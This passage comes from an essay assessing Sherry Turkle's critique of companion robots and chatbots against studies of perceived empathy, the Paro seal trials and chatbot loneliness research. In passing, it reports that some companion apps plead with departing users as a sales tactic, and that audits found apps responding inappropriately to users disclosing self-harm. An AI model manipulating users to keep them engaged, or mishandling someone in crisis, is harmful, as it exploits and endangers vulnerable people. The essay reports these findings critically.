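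Rubin, Perry and colleagues tested the question more directly in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), which reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. An AI wrote the replies, which the researchers attributed to either a person or an AI. According to a summary by Hebrew University, participants rated the same replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. Their ratings fell when they suspected, unprompted, that a human writer had used AI. The results held across different reply lengths, delays and language models. Participants also consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, they were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot.

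The effect came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the participant's feelings and caring about them. A general dislike of AI would probably have lowered the ratings of all replies about equally. The pattern makes more sense if people think that only someone who can feel can share a feeling. The experiments therefore suggest that most people still use words like empathy much as Turkle does, which supports her conceptual claim but counts against her cultural one.

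*AI-Generated Empathy*, a July 2026 review, finds across recent research that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but rate a text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. They still prefer human empathy, in some cases even when they have rated the AI's higher or must wait for the human's. Danaher wrote in 2017 that robots' performances were not yet good enough for friendship. AI now performs better than people in short written replies, but people still care who wrote them.

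This does not refute Turkle completely. The review also notes that more people are turning to AI for emotional support, and someone who would prefer a person may use a chatbot because no person is available. The experiments cannot show whether people cared more about authenticity in the past. People who have talked to the same chatbot for months may also feel differently about it than study participants do.

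The findings also bear on an objection from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. In *Personal Robots, Appearance, and Human Good* (2009), he accepts that existing robots feel nothing, but argues that ethics should start from how robots appear to people and what living with them does to people. He thinks that what is good for people "can only exist and flourish in practice", so we should study people's lives with robots before deciding whether friendship or love with them is possible. Turkle had once sounded similar. Joho the Blog's *Sherry Turkle on Identity* (2002) reports a talk in which she said that the old concept of authenticity no longer held and that we should take our new relationships "on their own terms".

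But the experiments suggest that appearance and inner states are hard to separate in practice. The same words appear different to people depending on whether they think someone feels what the words express. Coeckelbergh could answer that this difference depends only on people's beliefs, which change. He expects people who grow up with personal robots to experience them differently from people who first meet them in old age. If he is right, Turkle's cultural claim may have been premature and could still come true.

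### Can a comforting bond be bad for someone?

Turkle says the answer to her moral question does not depend on what robots can do "today or in the future". Yet she also leaves open whether robots might one day deserve our feelings. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if a robot really cared about its owner, the attachment would no longer rest on a fiction.

Sparrow's article on robot dogs, published five years earlier, argues for a similar concern. Sparrow says that a robot pet can provide most of its apparent benefits only if its owner mistakes it, consciously or not, for a real animal. Owners who benefit much from one must therefore be deceiving themselves. Sparrow holds that people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world as it is. Giving in to the illusion violates this duty, and designers who encourage the illusion act wrongly. Sparrow quotes promotional material that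 called AIBO "a true companion with real emotions and instincts".

Sparrow argues that pleasant feelings are not enough. He imagines connecting grandparents in a nursing home to a machine that gives them the experience of parties, ballroom dances and skiing while they lie alone in bed. He thinks few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents agreed to it. Unlike Turkle, Sparrow says outright that his argument would no longer apply if someone built a robot with a real personality.

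The argument depends on whether attachment requires a false belief. Sparrow concedes that owners know their pet is a robot, so he has to claim that they are subconsciously mistaken. His only evidence for this is the attachment itself, which makes the claim very hard to test. People also cry over characters in novels without believing, even unconsciously, that the characters exist. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno rejects the charge that affection for robot pets is sentimental. In a thesis on robot friendship, Ruby Jean Hornsby distinguishes deluded users, who believe that a robot is their friend, from users who are playing a game. Sparrow's argument seems sound for the first group and for companies that mislead their customers, but not for users who know they are playing.

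A relationship could also be bad for someone by affecting their character, even if they believe nothing false. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, holds that people can show real vices in how they treat robots, and asks whether they can show virtues too. In 2002 he argued that kindness to a robot is impossible because there is nobody to be kind to. On that view, forcing a pen into Kismet's mouth might reveal something bad about a person, but feeding it a clay cake would not reveal generosity. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, disputes this asymmetry and asks how much illusion it takes to prevent virtue.

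Turkle's concern about how robots affect character draws on the work of the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut. He described people with a fragile sense of self who turn another person into a "self object", which they experience as part of themselves. The other person must be constantly attuned to their inner state, and inevitably disappoints them. Turkle suggests that a robot that seemed alive but never disappointed anyone could fill this role better than a human. She asks whether we want to encourage narcissism in this way. This is a hypothesis, since she gives no example of a robot making someone more narcissistic.

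Kahn and colleagues give a reason to take Kohut's problem seriously, especially for children. They draw on theories of moral development in which children learn by adjusting their wishes to those of others, and they write that children would find this difficult if their main relationships were with slaves who served them. But they also imagine a robot that refuses to keep playing a seven-year-old's favorite card game and tells him to go home if he will not compromise. The boy then suggests a game that they both like. Such a robot would feel no more than an obedient one, but it would make a poor self object. Kohut's problem therefore seems to come from machines that always give way to their users, and a designer could avoid it without giving a machine any feelings.

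## Do companions that feel nothing help or harm the people who use them?

Turkle and her colleagues took robots into Massachusetts nursing homes, where some residents felt better for having them. Ruth, 72, was depressed because her son had broken off contact with her. She decided that Paro, the robot seal, was depressed too, and she stroked it and told it, "Yes, you're sad, aren't you." Turkle writes that Ruth comforted herself by trying to comfort the robot. Turkle's book *Alone Together* tells what appears to be the same story about a woman named Miriam. In that version, according to tech-human's *Alone Together*, Paro turned its head toward her and purred. The two accounts should probably count as one case.

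Jonathan and Andy, both 74, each had a robotic doll called My Real Baby. Jonathan kept his in his room and wished it were a bit smarter, because he would rather discuss his problems with a robot than with a person. "The robot wouldn't criticize me," he said. Andy saw something of his ex-wife Rose in his doll's eyes, and he chatted with it about the day's events. Seeing its face when he woke made him feel "like somebody is watching over me".

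Ruth fits Turkle's account of nurturance because she looked after a robot that seemed to need care. Jonathan and Andy wanted something different. Jonathan hoped for a listener who would not judge him, and Andy felt that somebody was watching over him. Turkle's later worries about chatbots mostly concern what these two men wanted.

In *A Sociable Robot to Encourage Social Interaction among the Elderly*, Kidd, Taggart and Turkle (2006) tried to measure what Paro added. They worked with about 23 residents of two nursing homes, made 12 visits over four months, and compared Paro switched on, Paro switched off and no Paro. About a third of the residents formed a special attachment to the robot. Ratings tended to favor the active robot, but the researchers doubted their questionnaire data, and with so few participants a modest difference could easily be due to chance.

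They recommended that residents share the robots, which makes sense if the aim is to get people talking to each other. Everyone can talk about a seal in the common room, but a man who keeps a doll in his bedroom has a reason to stay there. Turkle noticed both possibilities in 2007, when she wrote that Paro gave residents something to talk about and something new to talk to.

The staff were enthusiastic. "The only one who's not happy here is the sociologist," Turkle told a lecture audience in November 2006. Kidd and colleagues report that staff bought three more My Real Baby dolls, while MIT News' account of the lecture, *Robotic pets may be bad medicine for melancholy*, puts the number at 25. The figures may refer to different homes or dates, but if they describe the same purchase, the research paper is the better source. Either way, the purchase shows that staff found the dolls soothing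 for residents, who are less work when calm, but it doesn't show that residents were better off.

### Paro against a stuffed seal

A larger trial tested whether the robot's behavior matters. Moyle and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. Some facilities gave residents Paro for 15 minutes three times a week over ten weeks, some gave them the same seal with its robotic functions disabled, and the rest continued usual care.

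Residents looked at and talked to the working Paro more than the disabled one. In video recordings, residents with the working Paro also showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who received usual care. But they did not clearly do better on mood or agitation than residents with the disabled seal, and scores on a standard agitation scale did not differ among the three groups.

The cues that Turkle calls Darwinian buttons held people's attention, but much of the comfort may have come from holding something soft. This weakens the case for Paro, the robotic seal, more than the case for comfort objects. If a stuffed seal soothes someone nearly as well, a nursing home can offer it without suggesting that it understands anything.

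The evidence on loneliness is weaker still. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and three colleagues, cites an earlier meta-analysis that found no significant effect of robot pets on loneliness. The most effective approaches involved good one-to-one contact with another person.

### A robot or nothing?

Defenders of robot companions often argue that because nursing homes are short of staff and families have little time, the choice for many residents is between a robot and nothing, and a robot seems better than nothing. Turkle reports that families found it easier to leave an elderly parent playing with Paro than staring at a wall or a television.

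Turkle objects that people created this shortage of carers and then treated it as a fact of nature. Her 2007 article gives the example of Japan, whose government had foreseen decades earlier that it would have too few young people to care for the old. It could have let foreigners do the work, but it chose to build robots. Turkle made the same argument about chatbots in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, an interview with Laine Perfas (2026). She said that of course there will not be enough people in care work if society moves the funding to data centers.

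This is a good reply to a government planning its care system, but it is less help to a resident who has nobody to talk to this evening and cannot hire more nurses. A person could consistently give her the robot and also vote for more nurses. Turkle fears that giving residents robots makes people less likely to vote for more nurses, because a quiet resident no longer looks like a problem. That could well be true, but it is a claim about budgets and staffing, and she cannot test it by interviewing residents.

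Another weakness of the argument from scarcity is that "nothing" is rarely the only alternative, as the trial with the disabled seal shows. In some settings, the alternative can be another lonely person.

### What chatbots do for loneliness

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested this last possibility in a trial with 296 first-semester students, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Every day for two weeks, students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI "friend" designed to be as supportive as possible, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry, depending on their assigned group. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, by about nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, while chatting with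 the AI did no better than journaling.

The human partners were untrained and unpaid, and they had not been chosen for their kindness. Li's team had expected the chatbot to do about as well as these partners. But De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both would have favored the human partners.

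De Freitas's own experiments gave more encouraging results. Earlier researchers had mostly interviewed people who already used companion apps, who may differ from everyone else. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* instead assigned people to activities. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube videos, keeping a journal or doing nothing, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. The benefit was still there after a week of daily use but did not build up from session to session.

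The two sets of results may be compatible, because a conversation with a chatbot can make someone feel less lonely for the rest of the evening without making them less lonely two weeks later. A fellow student, unlike a chatbot, might also say hello on campus.

Longer trials do not settle the question, partly because their comparison groups differ. De Freitas describes a six-week trial he co-authored, in which college students who used a wellness-oriented AI companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university. The comparison group received no app, so some of the benefit could have come from taking part in any daily program. In the three-week trial that compared Replika with word games, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after that trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

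Averages can also hide extreme cases in both directions. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Nobody can know what would have happened to them otherwise, but dismissing what they said would be reckless. De Freitas also cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to depression and thoughts of self-harm. A trial of a few hundred mostly healthy people would probably miss both the people these apps may help in a crisis and those they may fail.

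### Heavier users are lonelier

The largest of these experiments came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

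Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence about ChatGPT's effects, because no group went without a chatbot and the season alone could have caused both.

People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialized less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' starting scores. This result best fits Turkle's warnings. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum, so people whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions registered in advance, which compared voices and topics. Random assignment supports those comparisons.

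The trial used GPT-4o, the model whose voice had alarmed Turkle. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, she describes how the voice catches in a way that sounds like concern. People who had the engaging voice were less dependent and slightly less lonely than people who typed, although one might expect such a voice to make people more dependent.

That result calls for caution because Fang and colleagues compared people who spent equal amounts of time with the chatbot, which may leave out part of the harm. The engaging voice kept people talking longer, about 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, and longer use was associated with worse outcomes. The participants were also light users, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot.

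In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied people much closer to Turkle's subject: users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. They surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were heavily involved at the start tended to stay involved, and those who stayed involved had lower wellbeing. These users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the association between sustained involvement and lower wellbeing.

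This could mean that chatbots displaced friends, or that people who lost touch with their friends turned to chatbots. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing all at once, so it can't show which came first. The association was also small. For people one standard deviation more involved at the start, continued use went with wellbeing only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey.

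A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, 404 Media reported in November 2026. This finding also leaves cause and effect unclear. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few can have replaced their friends entirely.

There is better evidence that losing a companion harms people, which could happen with Turkle's toys only if they broke. De Freitas describes what happened when Replika's maker removed its erotic roleplay feature. Users' Reddit posts became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health, and some wrote as if the companion they knew had gone. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a beloved pet. The children who wanted their own Furby "cured"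 were similarly attached to a particular toy. But they had the toy at home, whereas a company can change a chatbot overnight for all its users.

### Turkle's case in *Artificial Intimacy*

Turkle has tried such a companion herself. *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* (So, 2026) recounts that her research associate fed Turkle's memoir into ChatGPT and told it to play Turkle's mother, Harriet, who had died of cancer in 1968 after hiding her illness from her daughter. Turkle found the replies sentimental and full of clichés. She knew that nobody was there, but she kept asking "Harriet" intimate questions, including why she had left Turkle's father.

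*Artificial Intimacy* traces such conversations back to the Tamagotchi. People were ready to love the toys and robots of the 1990s and 2000s that seemed to love them. Social media then accustomed people to reaching for a screen when they were sad or bored, and Turkle told Laine Perfas that it was "the gateway drug to artificial intimacy". With generative AI, machines that can hold a conversation now have the appeal of the old toys. Turkle still calls these machines "relational artifacts" in *Artificial Intimacy*, as quoted by Cooperman (2026).

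A Tamagotchi demanded care, whereas a chatbot mostly offers it. The chatbot listens, remembers and reassures, and its user doesn't have to do anything in return. Some companion apps do plead with users who say goodbye, but that is a sales tactic, and the main attraction is still the attention users receive. Nurturance can explain Ruth's bond with the seal, but not why Jonathan wanted a listener who would never criticize him.

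The possible harm also changes when people receive attention from a companion instead of giving it. Someone who looks after a robot wastes some kindness on it but still practices being kind, while someone who only receives attention may get out of practice. Turkle argues that chatbots soothe whatever distress a user brings, while friends argue, worry and have tiresome needs of their own. People who grow used to chatbots may lose patience with friends. *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (Hayes, 2026) quotes her as saying, "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver."

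Her examples make this plausible but don't establish it. An eight-year-old boy in Chicago talks to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT on the same phone, and sees them as the same kind of thing. A man asks his chatbot whether he is emotionally withholding. Teachers describe pupils who seem unable to put themselves in another child's place. But teachers complained about pupils before chatbots existed, and the boy would know his grandparents as voices on a phone even without ChatGPT. In a 2025 survey that De Freitas cites, 31% of American teenagers found conversations with AI at least as satisfying as those with friends. This shows that some teenagers make the comparison, but not that they have become less satisfied with their friends. To test the claim, a study would have to measure how patient people are with one another before and after months of chatbot use.

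Turkle proposes that programs should not say "I". She calls their use of the word "the original sin" of artificial intimacy, because it implies that somebody is speaking. The proposal is appealingly simple, and a company could adopt it immediately. But people became attached to Paro and the Tamagotchi, which never said "I", and this suggests that removing the word would leave much of the attachment in place.

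A chatbot that says "I" and speaks frankly about itself may not help users much either. Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, describes the biologist Richard Dawkins asking the chatbot Claude what it was like to be Claude. It answered that it did not know whether it had an inner life. Dawkins became convinced that it was conscious, named it Claudia and kept any doubts from it "for fear of hurting her feelings". The chatbot had not asked for this protection, so perhaps nurturance remains in these relationships because people supply it themselves.

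Some of the book's supporting claims are weaker than its main argument. Cooperman quotes Turkle as writing that during a conversation with a chatbot "our mirror neurons go into a kind of overdrive", searching for an inner state that does not exist. Neuroscientists still dispute how much mirror neurons contribute to human empathy. According to Turkle's website, over 70% of teenagers "rely on AI for companionship and emotional support". In the survey De Freitas cites, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support.

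### How reviewers responded

Many reviewers welcomed the book. Gleick and Cooperman largely share its alarm, and So calls Turkle one of the foundational thinkers of digital life. In a passage quoted on Turkle's website, the *Financial Times* praised her grounding in academic literature and her "often haunting vignettes".

Earlier critics disliked Turkle's vignettes most. idiolect's *Review of Sherry Turkle’s Alone Together* (2011) complained of "page after page of anecdotes" in place of evidence. The reviewer admitted to reading the introduction and conclusion and skimming the rest, which is a poor basis for judging the book's evidence. The complaint still partly applies to *Artificial Intimacy*, because an interview can show that something happens to one person but not how often it happens or whether a chatbot caused it.

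Before chatbots became popular, the sociologist Nathan Jurgenson raised a deeper objection in *Fear of Screens*. He argued that critics in Turkle's genre begin with a fixed idea of real emotions and deep connection, then diagnose technology as a threat to it. Jurgenson worked as a researcher at Snapchat, so he had a stake in the question, but the objection does not depend on who makes it. If talking to a machine is a loss by definition, no amount of comfort can count in its favor. Turkle's claims about loneliness, patience and time with friends avoid this objection because researchers can measure all three without first deciding what is authentic.
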